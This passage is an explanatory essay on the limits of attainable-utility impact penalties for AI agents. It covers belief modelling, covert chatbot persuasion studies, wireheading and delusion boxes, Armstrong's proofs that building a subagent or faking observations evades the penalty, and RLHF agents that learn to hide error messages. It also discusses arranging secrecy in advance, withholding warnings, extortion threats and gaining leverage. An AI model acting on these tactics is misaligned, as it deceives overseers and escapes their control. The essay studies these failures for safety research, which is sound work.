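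The researchers tried this on puzzles in which agents walk between rooms and announce secrets, truthfully or not. In one puzzle with eight agents, the shortest plan found for the goal alone had 4 actions. With truth preferences added, the plan had 19 actions and satisfied 63 preferences, when at most 64 could be satisfied. In a harder puzzle of the same size, the planner satisfied only 37 within its 30-second search limit, although better plans existed. The results don't include how many preferences the goal-only plans satisfied by accident, so they show that planning with these preferences is feasible, but not how much the preferences improved the agents' beliefs.

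In this system, "true" means "true according to the planner". If an assistant wrongly thinks the deadline is Monday, a truth preference gives it a reason to convince the whole office that it is.

In work by Lepers and colleagues, an agent's reward depends directly on a model of what an observer believes. The modeled observer is Bayesian, meaning that it updates probabilities correctly on each new observation, and it assumes that the agent is heading more or less efficiently for some goal. In one maze, the agent earned more reward the more certain the observer was of its true destination. The agent repeatedly walked in and out of a visible cell on the left until the observer was nearly sure that it was going to the goal on the left, and only then went there. This behavior is helpful, but an agent that can compute how its movements affect an observer's beliefs could also use that ability to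 mislead. The model also assumes that the agent knows the complete state of the world and everything the observer sees.

Suppose designers use such a model to add the estimated probability that the manager knows about the deadline to the mail assistant's features. The assistant can compute this probability from the summary it sent, without observing the manager. Because the features now include an estimate of the manager's belief, an honest summary and a misleading one lead to different feature values. AUP's zero-penalty result therefore no longer applies, even if the belief affects only a vote on a committee that keeps no minutes.

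However, AUP penalizes changes in both directions. Telling the manager about a deadline they had overlooked changes the new feature about as much as hiding one does. Klassen and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier proposal to reward a robot for keeping a human's beliefs stable: if the world is changing, no one should want stable beliefs. A preference for true beliefs avoids this problem, but it requires judging which changes are good and which are bad, and AUP was meant to avoid that judgment.

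The model's accuracy is a deeper problem. In the zero-penalty case, if the original features include everything the assistant observes, it could not learn from its observations that its estimate of the belief was wrong. The model's accuracy would have to come from earlier data about other people whose beliefs someone had measured.

### Can language models infer what people believe?

Klassen and colleagues suggested that a sufficiently advanced language model might one day supply these estimates. In the classic test, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, Alice moves the ball to a basket, and the question is where Bob will look for it. Leading models now often answer such questions correctly. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces how one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, does so. Some of its internal components track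 whether a representation still matches the current state of the world, which is the comparison that the case of the eaten cake requires.

A model that answers a question correctly may still be wrong about who believes what. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to read 895 stories and list every relevant belief of every character. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy. When the researchers supplied the beliefs and asked the models to label them, the models correctly identified whether a belief was private, shared or public between 56% and 75% of the time, one of their weakest areas. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still thought a character knew about an event that happened while that character was absent.

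The 61.6 score is uncertain because another AI model wrote most of the reference lists, and replacing the AI judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points. The pattern of errors is more informative. The errors concern who has been told what, which an assistant would need to know.

A history-state value also requires predicting what people will do given what they believe. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 models, using real conversations from counseling and persuasion. Most of the models identified a speaker's mental state from the dialogue at least 80% of the time. But when they were given only a description of the mental state and asked which of four continuations followed, most scored around 25% or less, no better than guessing, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. The task is artificial, since an assistant would normally have the conversation as well, and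 models did better when they had it. Still, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the rest suggests this ability was emerging quickly. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably better.

Part of the difficulty is record-keeping, which software can do. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o translate each story into a formal list of events, then used an ordinary program to track where everything was and who had seen or heard what. On a test about people in a household, accuracy rose from 61% to 88%, above the human score of 82.5%. A mail assistant could keep a similar record of who received which message, but the record would not show who had read the messages carefully or what people had said in person.

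The remaining weakness is sensitivity to wording. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) found that the word "thinks" makes models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, even when the character's belief is true. This matters more for a penalty than for a test, because an agent trained against a belief model has an incentive to find phrasings that the model misjudges.

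### Measuring a change of mind

In all of these tests, somebody wrote down the correct answer, but there is no answer key for real people's mental states. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on long real-world conversations, notes that researchers in this field keep constructing mental states because they cannot observe them. Persuasion experiments do measure real changes of mind by asking people about their views.

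For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned participants to one of three groups for eight more weeks. One group used an unmodified chatbot. Another used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic at the end.

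Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, hidden persuasion shifted answers by roughly 1 percentage point and the open conversation by roughly 21. Hidden persuasion was weak partly because the topic rarely came up, and four in ten people in that group never encountered it. Those who did encounter it didn't change their attitudes much either, probably because a passing remark is less convincing than a sustained argument.

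This result is reassuring about the size of the problem, at least for this method of persuasion, but less so about detecting it. The researchers had logs of more than 92,000 sessions from the hidden-persuasion group, but they needed surveys of about 2,600 people to find the change in attitudes, which was only just distinguishable from zero. People in that group also reported that the chatbot seemed more biased and that they were less inclined to keep using it, yet they sent about as many messages as everyone else. (The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which would have hidden some of any decline.) A penalty based on how much people use the chatbot would have missed both the persuasion and the dissatisfaction that the surveys found.

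Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says, so auditors can look for it there. Checking its output may be the most practical safeguard for chatbots, but this works less well when beliefs change because an agent left something out or moved the dishes while nobody was looking. An auditor would have to read the supplier's complaint as well as the misleading summary to notice that the summary omits a deadline.

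Researchers can also use surveys to train a model of belief change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The researchers used more than 56,000 of these conversations to train a model that predicts, at each turn, how much a reply will change the listener's mind. This is close to the belief feature that an impact penalty would need. Using it to choose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates made open-source models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive.

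## Control over what the agent and others can observe

An agent can influence people's beliefs without sending them persuasive messages if it controls an information channel. An information channel is any route by which someone learns about the world, such as a sensor, a report or a news feed. The agent depends on such channels too. If the hallway robot tapes a photograph over its own camera, it changes the features on which its AUP penalty depends, which can make the penalty meaningless. If it turns the landlord's security camera to the wall, the landlord sees less but the robot's own images stay the same, so the penalty may hardly change.

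### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would falsify their own inputs if they could. They imagined a *delusion box* that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent writes the box's program, which turns the environment's real output into the agent's observation. The initial program passes everything through unchanged.

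A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so if it has a box that controls what it observes, it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. The agent's expected reward per step is more than P if it uses the box, and less than P·r̄ + (1 − P) if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r̄). For example, if r̄ is 1/2, it will use the box once P is above 2/3.

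An agent with a fixed goal, scored on its observations, also uses the box if it can produce the right observations faster that way than by acting. An agent rewarded for predicting its next input uses the box too, because it can make its inputs monotonous. Of the agents Ring and Orseau studied, only the one rewarded for gaining knowledge would leave the box alone most of the time, because it learns nothing new about the world outside from output it has programmed itself.

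Researchers call this behavior *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward center of their own brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, called the delusion box a precise analogy to that experiment for reinforcement-learning agents, and favored scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs. More experience would not solve the problem by itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an agent that gets a large reward may conclude that people were pleased because the reward was sent, a conclusion that no observation can refute.

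AUP's auxiliary rewards are goals scored on observations, so a delusion box would affect them too. In the earlier example, the misleading summary led to a cut in the training fund, which lowered one attainable utility by about 7.2. If the assistant can decide what its own features show from the next step on, then with γ = 0.95 it can collect 19 units of that auxiliary reward after the misleading summary and 19 after doing nothing, so the difference is zero. The difference is also zero for every other auxiliary reward on those features, and for every action that leaves the assistant's control over them intact.

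AUP offers some protection here, because *acquiring* such control would raise nearly every attainable utility at once. But the one-step comparison weakens this protection, as it did with the off-switch. If the assistant could also take control a step later, taking it now changes each attainable utility by only about 1. Once it has control, the assistant can do anything to the training fund without any penalty from these rewards.

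Turner knew that the best way to pursue many auxiliary goals would be to fake the observations. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he treated an agent's ability to fake them as a measure of its power, since an agent that has been switched off or has run out of resources can't do so. This is a reasonable defense of AUP as a limit on the agent's power, but it doesn't help with the vase or the fund, because a faked picture of either earns the same auxiliary reward as the real thing.

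### Keeping the penalty small by faking observations

The agents with a delusion box use it to score highly. An agent under AUP has a different reason to falsify its observations, which is to keep its attainable utilities constant. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists *observational wireheading*, which Turner credits to Daniel Demski, as one way to game the penalty. The agent builds a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and displays matching observations. If the agent were to pursue an auxiliary goal, the device would show it just as much success as it could have had before. Its attainable utilities therefore don't change, and it can pursue its main goal without incurring the penalty.

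This only works if the main reward doesn't depend on the faked observations. That condition is easy to meet. The SafeLife experiments met it, for example, although the agent there couldn't fake the screen.

In September 2018, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong turned the idea into a proof about AUP's original formulation. That formulation sums over all computable goals, weighting each goal u by 2^(−l(u)), where l(u) is the length of the program that expresses u.

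On its first turn, the agent can choose among three actions. The no-op, ∅, and a second action, a_null, both do nothing. The third, a_sub, creates a powerful *subagent*, a separate agent that works for the first one. The subagent keeps the original agent's future observations exactly as they would have been anyway, and otherwise maximizes the main goal, such as the number of paperclips in the world. After the first turn, all three actions do nothing.

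If the auxiliary goals depended only on observations, the zero-penalty result would settle the matter. But goals in the 2018 version can also depend on the agent's actions. One such goal is the best guess at how many paperclips exist, given everything the agent has done and seen. The agent has done a_sub, so this guess is very high, and the goal does register the subagent. Armstrong's proof shows that this makes no difference to the comparison with a_null:

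1. Define an operation σ on histories. If the first action is a_sub, σ changes it to a_null, and if it is a_null, σ changes it to a_sub. Everything else stays the same. Applying σ twice restores the original history, which makes σ an *involution*.
2. Give every goal u a mirror image, σ(u), which grades each history as u would grade the swapped one. The mirror image of the paperclip guess treats the unconnected button as if it had created the subagent, and ignores the real subagent.
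3. To turn a program for u into one for σ(u), one only has to add a short instruction to swap two actions. The two programs are therefore about equally long, and the two goals have about the same weight.
4. Future observations have the same probabilities after a_sub as after a_null. So the attainable utility of u after a_sub equals that of σ(u) after a_null. After the no-op, u and σ(u) have equal attainable utilities, because σ leaves those histories alone.
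5. Every term in the penalty for a_sub therefore has a partner of about the same size in the penalty for a_null.

In symbols, for the first step:

$$\sum_u 2^{-l(u)}\left|Q_u(a_{\text{sub}})-Q_u(\varnothing)\right| \;\approx\; \sum_u 2^{-l(\sigma(u))}\left|Q_{\sigma(u)}(a_{\text{null}})-Q_{\sigma(u)}(\varnothing)\right|$$

The left side is the penalty for a_sub. The right side is the penalty for a_null, because running through all the mirror images is the same as running through all the goals. The same argument applies to the penalties at later steps. Creating a subagent that takes over the world therefore incurs about the same penalty as pressing a button that does nothing.

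Any weight on this penalty that lets the agent press the useless button also lets it create the subagent, which helps the main goal far more than pressing the button does. The proof doesn't show that the penalty is small.

Armstrong's explanation was that σ preserves the length of a goal but not whether the goal has anything to do with the world. Designers could break the symmetry by listing the variables that matter in the world, since they wouldn't include the mirror images, but AUP was supposed to make such a list unnecessary. Later versions of AUP, which use random rewards on observation features, have the same problem. Those rewards don't depend on the agent's actions, so the zero-penalty result applies directly and the agent incurs no penalty for creating the subagent.

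The assumption that all future observations keep exactly the same probabilities is very strong, and no current office assistant could make it true. But small imperfections wouldn't change much, because the earlier bound on the Q-values limits the penalty they can produce. Partial control is a more realistic worry. An assistant that can falsify only its observations of the budget would remove only the part of the penalty that depends on the budget.

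Armstrong later defined wireheading more broadly in *Defining AI wireheading*. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, and afterwards the channel no longer measures it. For AUP, the features are the measurement channel, and the goal is low impact.

### Intent verification

Turner replied that he had already proposed a remedy, *intent verification*. It assumes that an agent working towards its main goal should only take actions that make that goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Any other action is probably an attempt to get around the penalty. Utilities in the 2018 version lie between 0 and 1, so an extra penalty of 1.01 is enough to rule an action out.

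*Towards a New Impact Measure* sketches two forms of the test. If actions are very fine-grained, such as single movements, every action that doesn't improve the prospects of the main goal gets the extra penalty. Turner expected that building a wireheading device would involve many such actions. If actions are coarse, such as "go to the store and buy food", the agent may only choose between doing nothing and whatever is best for the main goal. The test then excludes creating a subagent that has to keep up a pretense, because this is less effective than taking over the world. Taking over the world openly would pass the test but incur a large ordinary penalty.

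Armstrong objected that the test also excludes honest restraint. A low-impact plan is by design not the best plan for the main goal, so if it is divided finely enough, some of its steps must work against that goal. In his example, an agent orders one paperclip from a machine. The machine asks whether the agent is sure it doesn't want any more, and the agent says yes, which is a mistake if the goal is to make paperclips. The machine might also ask whether the agent is sure it doesn't want help with wireheading to avoid the penalty. Armstrong thought the test could not distinguish between these two kinds of suboptimal step.

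Turner fairly replied that the test compares against doing nothing, not against the best plan, and one paperclip is better than none. But he conceded that it was an open question how many gentle plans would pass. The fine-grained test also fails to exclude the subagent in Armstrong's example, because creating it is a single action that helps the main goal enormously. Only the coarse test excludes it, and Turner thought that working with such coarse actions made little sense.

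Another commenter found a side effect of the test. In a fully predictable world, an agent gains nothing by starting a plan today if the plan would work just as well tomorrow, so starting it fails the test until the last possible moment. Turner agreed, but didn't expect such worlds to be common.

The public exchange ended when Armstrong suggested a private conversation and Turner accepted. The AUP formulas that Turner and colleagues tested in 2019 and 2020 don't include intent verification. In a comment on *Appendix*, part of Armstrong's 2020 argument about subagents, Turner described the underlying problem, an agent's ability to make its measured power diverge from its actual power, as "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

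### Keeping information from other people

AUP penalizes the agent for losing its own access to information, but may not penalize it when other people lose theirs. If the mail assistant loses access to a folder, the penalty rises because every auxiliary reward that depends on the folder becomes harder to pursue. The manager's loss of access to the same folder doesn't have this effect, because the assistant can still do everything it could do before.

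A filter that moves the auditor's weekly messages to a folder nobody opens changes the number of messages in each folder by the same amount as one that moves a weekly newsletter there. In both cases, the assistant can still read all the messages and can put them back at any time. The penalties for the two filters can therefore differ only because of what the manager or the auditor might do later, and only if this would eventually show up in the mailbox.

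*Withholding* information is even easier. If a warning arrives that only the assistant can see, staying silent is the no-op and incurs no penalty, while telling the manager could well incur one.

Approval incentives offer only limited protection here, because the agent can influence what people find out. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of discovery and shutdown lowered each attainable utility by about 0.36. If the assistant has already reduced that chance to 1%, the loss is about 0.036. The harm to the manager is no smaller in the second case, and may be greater because nobody corrects it.

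If the assistant covers up the misleading summary only after it is out, the cover-up makes shutdown less likely, which raises every attainable utility by about 0.32 compared with doing nothing. The formula uses an absolute value, so this increase adds to the penalty. The total penalty is then about 0.68, more than the assistant would have incurred without a cover-up. Turner proved that, in the 2018 version, no later action can reduce a plan's total penalty.

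Before the summary exists, however, there is nothing to discover, so arranging for nobody to check barely changes the chance of shutdown. AUP therefore discourages covering things up afterwards but can encourage arranging secrecy in advance. *Towards a New Impact Measure* calls the general tactic of using earlier actions to reduce the penalty for later ones *ex ante offsetting*. It also lists *concealment*, which means reducing the impact of people's reactions to the agent's plans. Intent verification was supposed to prevent both.

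### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The same incentive appears when human judgment supplies the reward instead of the penalty, and the theory for this case is more developed. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task and say which they prefer. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and the AI trains on that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when these people see only part of each attempt.

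In their model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from what they saw, and tends to prefer the attempt that seems better according to that belief. Write J for the value that a policy really produces on average, and J_obs for the value that it appears to produce. Ordinary RLHF leads to a policy that maximizes J_obs. The difference between the two consists of the evaluator's errors:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

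E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates an attempt, counting zero when they don't, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate one. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a policy that is really the best:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy makes the evaluator overestimate more (E⁺ is higher), and it looks better (J_obs is higher).
- **Overjustification.** The policy makes the evaluator underestimate less (E⁻ is lower), but it is really worse (J is lower).

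They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of these failures relative to any truly best policy that doesn't also look best. The policy has a lower J than the truly best one but a higher J_obs, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed and that a successful installation is worth 2. A failure that people know about is worth −1, a hidden failure is worth −2 because nobody repairs it, and not trying is worth 0. On average, trying is then worth 0.5 if the agent leaves errors visible and 0 if it hides them.

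The evaluator sees only a log. If the log is silent, they think there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, so they value a silent log at −0.2. An agent that hides its errors therefore appears to be worth (2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for an agent that leaves them visible, and RLHF trains the agent to hide them. With these numbers, RLHF favors hiding errors as long as the evaluator thinks there is less than a 50% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure.

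Overjustification is less sinister. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor going through last week's work. The advisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

The researchers also trained agents on feedback from a simulated evaluator in two small installation tasks. They calculated in advance how suspicious the evaluator would have to be before hiding errors no longer benefited the agents, and the agents stopped hiding errors at exactly that level. The prediction of a similar threshold for overly long logs was wrong in only four cases. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't measure how suspicious real people are, because the evaluator was a formula.

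Designers can correct for an evaluator's limited view if they know what the evaluator sees and how they interpret it. In four test settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modeled this limited view found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so even unlimited feedback can't show whether the evaluator objects to hiding them.

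*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) further develops the idea of modeling evaluators' beliefs. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the original result to language-model agents whose evaluators see mainly the final outcome. They object that belief models specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks.

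### When hiding something helps

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an assistant that shares its user's goals can have reason to hide things from the user. In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI assistant have the same reward function, but only the human knows what it is. In the paper's version, each may also see things that the other doesn't.

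They say an action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human strictly more information. One view contains more information than another if you could produce the poorer view from the richer one by deleting or blurring things, without knowing the true state. Unless the agent's features include the human's view, AUP could distinguish two such actions only through what the human does next, as with the two mail filters.

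Shared goals often favor openness. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it. With a log, the human runs it only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though this reveals its failures. It maximizes what the human actually gets, whereas the agent trained with RLHF hid its errors because it was maximizing how good its work looked.

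But Emmons and colleagues also found three incentives for a perfectly aligned assistant to interfere with what the human observes. One arises when the assistant knows something that it has no other way to communicate. If the human has to pick a software version from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions will work, the assistant's best option is to remove the ones that won't. Another arises when the assistant needs to find out what the human likes. It can make two similar machines look different, see which kind the human chooses, and use this later.

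The remaining incentive comes from human error. A human must choose between a wrong setting worth 0 and a right one worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. In the model, people make more mistakes when less seems to be at stake. With the manual, they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1, and they average about 3.86. With the summary, they always expect the better setting to be worth 4, and they average about 3.93. The gain is tiny and depends on this particular model of human error.

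Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant does not need to interfere in order to communicate if it can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. The need also disappears if one judges the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions, because a human who knows that the assistant always removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. In practice, people have limited time for messages and rarely know an assistant's policy in such detail.

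These results complicate an obvious repair to AUP, penalizing any action that reduces what people can see. In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a human chose between five products, and the assistant could hide some of them. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers. The human saw one number for each product, and the assistant saw the other for some of them. When the assistant had no information of its own, every product it hid made the result worse. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, though hiding too many wasted what the human knew. A flat penalty on hiding would be right when the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, but it would also discourage useful filtering, such as keeping spam out of the manager's inbox.

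## Social and institutional leverage

An agent can also gain influence without anyone holding a false belief or losing access to information. Suppose a company's finance director lets any purchase under $5,000 go through once the mail assistant has confirmed it. Everyone in the office understands the rule. The assistant can now speed up or stall hundreds of orders.

*Leverage* is the ability to get outcomes through what other people or institutions will do. Its sources include delegated authority, a favor that someone means to return, a credible threat, a vote that can tip a committee, and dependence, as when nobody else in the office knows how to file a customs form.

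The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a useful definition in 1957, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* quotes. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. In terms of probabilities, the assistant's leverage over some act y, such as the director signing a contract, is

$$L(y) = \max_{\pi} P(y \mid h, \pi) - P(y \mid h, \text{no-op at every step})$$

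Here h is the history so far and π is any policy the assistant could follow from now on. If the director would sign with probability 0.9 when the assistant asks in the most effective way, and with probability 0.2 when it does nothing, L(y) is 0.7. This value doesn't depend on whether the director's beliefs are true, so a planner that prefers true beliefs could satisfy that preference completely and still leave the assistant with a leverage of 0.7.

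Dahl and his colleagues studied open conflicts over major decisions in New Haven. They looked at whose preferences prevailed and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Critics replied that powerful people also decide which questions come up for decision. The social theorist Steven Lukes added a kind of power that involves no conflict. People may come to want what suits the powerful, or they may keep quiet because they expect a bad reaction, so the powerful don't have to do anything.

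The mailbox records most of this leverage poorly. If the assistant recommends one supplier and the manager's deputy prefers another, the order shows whose choice prevailed. But if the assistant drafts the agenda for Monday's meeting and leaves out the deputy's complaint, the agenda in the mailbox looks like any other. And if colleagues stop proposing purchases that the assistant usually stalls, the only sign of its power is the absence of those proposals.

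Social scientists have the same difficulty with human institutions, because agreement that results from power can look just like real agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lukes also thought of power as affecting people against their interests. Applying that idea would require judging what people's interests are, which AUP was meant to avoid.

### A vote that becomes decisive

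We can calculate leverage in voting exactly. *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004) explains the standard measure, the *Banzhaf index*. A member is *critical* in a coalition if the coalition wins with that member and loses without it. With N members, each member belongs to 2^(N−1) possible coalitions. A member's absolute Banzhaf index is the share of these in which that member is critical.

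In the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg could make a difference only if the other countries in favor had exactly 11 votes between them. Each of those countries had an even number of votes, so they could never total 11, and Luxembourg had no voting power.

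Now suppose that Belgium had received one more vote and nothing else had changed:

| Member | Votes before | Critical in (of 32) | Votes after | Critical in (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| Belgium | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Luxembourg goes from powerless to as powerful as the Netherlands, although it still has one vote. Yet the result changes in only three of the 64 possible ways to vote, those where Belgium, Luxembourg and exactly two of the large countries are in favor and the Netherlands is against. Until the governments split that way, every decision is the same as it would have been before, so someone watching the decisions couldn't tell that Luxembourg had gained power.

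Voting power can even move in the opposite direction to vote share. Życzkowski and Słomczyński describe a parliament in which a party grows from 20 seats to 26 when a rival breaks up, but loses all its power because another party gains a majority in the same reshuffle. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) describes the "paradox of new members", in which enlargement can give an existing member more power even though its share of the votes falls.

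The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, so it measures potential power. If the three large countries always vote together, they decide everything by themselves, and the extra Belgian vote gives Luxembourg no actual power. To measure a member's actual leverage, you need to know how the others tend to vote.

### Unused leverage and attainable utility

Leverage is what others would do if the agent asked, so it may not affect the features until the agent uses it. For example, an office's mailbox can be the same whether or not the director would sign anything the assistant forwards, and direct registration doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

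However, attainable utility also depends on what the agent *could* do, which may include asking the director. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 when a signed contract arrives in the mailbox. Its attainable utility is the highest probability of a signature the assistant can achieve, discounted for the delay. Apart from the discount, this is the first term in the formula for L(y). So an action that raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9 can change the penalty even if the assistant never asks for a signature.

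The same is true of a vote. Suppose six departments approve purchases under the 1958 rules, and the smallest lets the assistant cast its single vote, which at first makes no difference to the outcome. The assistant correctly points out that a medium-sized department has grown and deserves a third vote. Once that department gets it, and if the other departments vote at random, the assistant can raise the chance of approval from 7/32 to 10/32 by voting yes. If the approval notice arrives 20 steps later and γ is 0.95, the attainable utility of getting an approval rises by about 0.034.

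This is a small number, and averaging over 30 auxiliary rewards and multiplying by a λ of 0.1 reduces it to about 0.0001. It disappears altogether if the assistant could have made the same remark one step later and still been in time for the vote. But in principle AUP can register leverage that nobody has used, provided that the leverage could affect the features and the agent has an accurate model of the people around it. Such a model would have to contain:

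- the formal rules, such as who may approve what and how votes add up;
- how each person would respond to requests, offers and threats, including ones the assistant has never made;
- how these responses change with use, since people return a favor once and may stop believing a threat that comes too often;
- how whatever people do as a result would eventually show up in the mailbox.

People's responses to things that have never happened are the hardest to predict, because a learned Q-network has no examples of them. The assistant could ask the director to skip a check to find out whether the director would agree, but that would use the leverage that the penalty is supposed to discourage it from acquiring. A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people respond to threats and favors, which should help it predict people in general. But that text wouldn't show that this particular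 director feels indebted to the assistant for covering up a mistake last spring.

### A threat that changes little physically

Extortion is a good test of the argument because a threat can give an agent a lot of power with very little physical change. In a 2018 online discussion of what an impact measure should achieve, a commenter asked Turner about an AI that threatens to cause extreme suffering, possibly inside a computer simulation, as a bargaining tactic. Turner had already conceded that AUP does nothing about suffering inside the agent's own computations.

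Turner appealed to approval incentives, arguing that people would know if an AI extorted them and would probably switch it off. The commenter replied that the AI could extort some other group and force them to keep quiet, or demand that nobody switch it off before the planned time.

Turner didn't think the demand would be credible. The 2018 version of AUP assesses each action as if the agent did nothing afterwards, and Turner thought people could tell that the threat was the last step in the agent's plan. For the other group, he said the answer depended on what the extortion was for. If it brought the agent power, the penalty would reflect this, because AUP depends on what the agent could attain, not on how similar two states of the world look.

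That reply is fair for power that the agent gains, but a threat may mostly use power that the agent already has. Also, as with the off-switch, a one-step comparison barely penalizes a gain that the agent could also make a step later. If a threat would immediately get the assistant access to an archive worth 10 to some auxiliary goal, making the threat now changes the attainable utility by only 0.5. Designers would have to hope that the penalty had already stopped the assistant from getting into a position to make threats.

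The argument about credibility also has a gap, because the agent goes silent after the threat only in the calculation. In reality it keeps acting, and people who would ignore a single threat may give in to repeated ones. The commenter said they had no good intuition for what an AUP agent would do and asked for worked examples with realistic goals. Turner promised a longer series of posts on his reasoning, and the exchange ended without settling the question.

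### Power held by another agent

AUP measures what the agent itself could attain. In 2020 Armstrong used this to construct cases in which a second agent holds the power. The subagent in his 2018 proof had to keep the first agent's observations unchanged, but the 2020 subagents can act where the first agent observes them.

In the *Appendix* example, a robot stands in a long corridor and gets its reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and any robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. The auxiliary reward is for pressing a red button reachable only by teleporting, so the robot's attainable utility for this reward depends on how close it is to a glowing square. With a heavy enough penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest square. This is what AUP is supposed to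 achieve, since the robot does its job without becoming able to teleport.

But if there are spare parts nearby, the robot can build a second robot instead. The first robot stays where it is, so its distance to the glowing squares doesn't change. Once the second robot is ready, the first one does nothing forever, which incurs no penalty. The second robot steps on a glowing square, teleports to the blue button and collects the reward for both. Richer features would not solve this problem, because the whole board is already visible and the penalty is based on the first robot's options rather than the second's.

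Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) examines more versions of AUP. In one, the new robot would be powerful enough to change the first robot's prospects as soon as it was switched on. The first robot therefore programs it to do nothing for two turns and then whatever it likes, so a one-step comparison at activation finds no difference. Armstrong also considers a version that compares against a world where the agent had never acted. In that version, a subagent still generally lets the agent become more powerful than the penalty should allow, but it doesn't let the agent become weaker.

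If the first robot could shout "go to the red button" and the second would obey, the first robot's attainable utility would rise and so would the penalty. AUP therefore penalizes gaining power over an agent that follows orders, but not gaining an ally that shares the agent's goal without taking its orders. In an office, the mail assistant could persuade the company to buy a purchasing program that, like the assistant, works to keep the inbox empty.

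One repair is to count what the subagent could attain as well, but Armstrong objected that nobody knows how to identify a subagent. A subagent's programming keeps it from stopping at the red button, just as momentum keeps a boulder rolling past the button from stopping there. If the penalty includes what the subagent *could* have done, it is hard to say why it should exclude what the boulder could have done. Using a human power metric instead, which measures how many goals people could attain, would avoid having to decide which objects count as agents.

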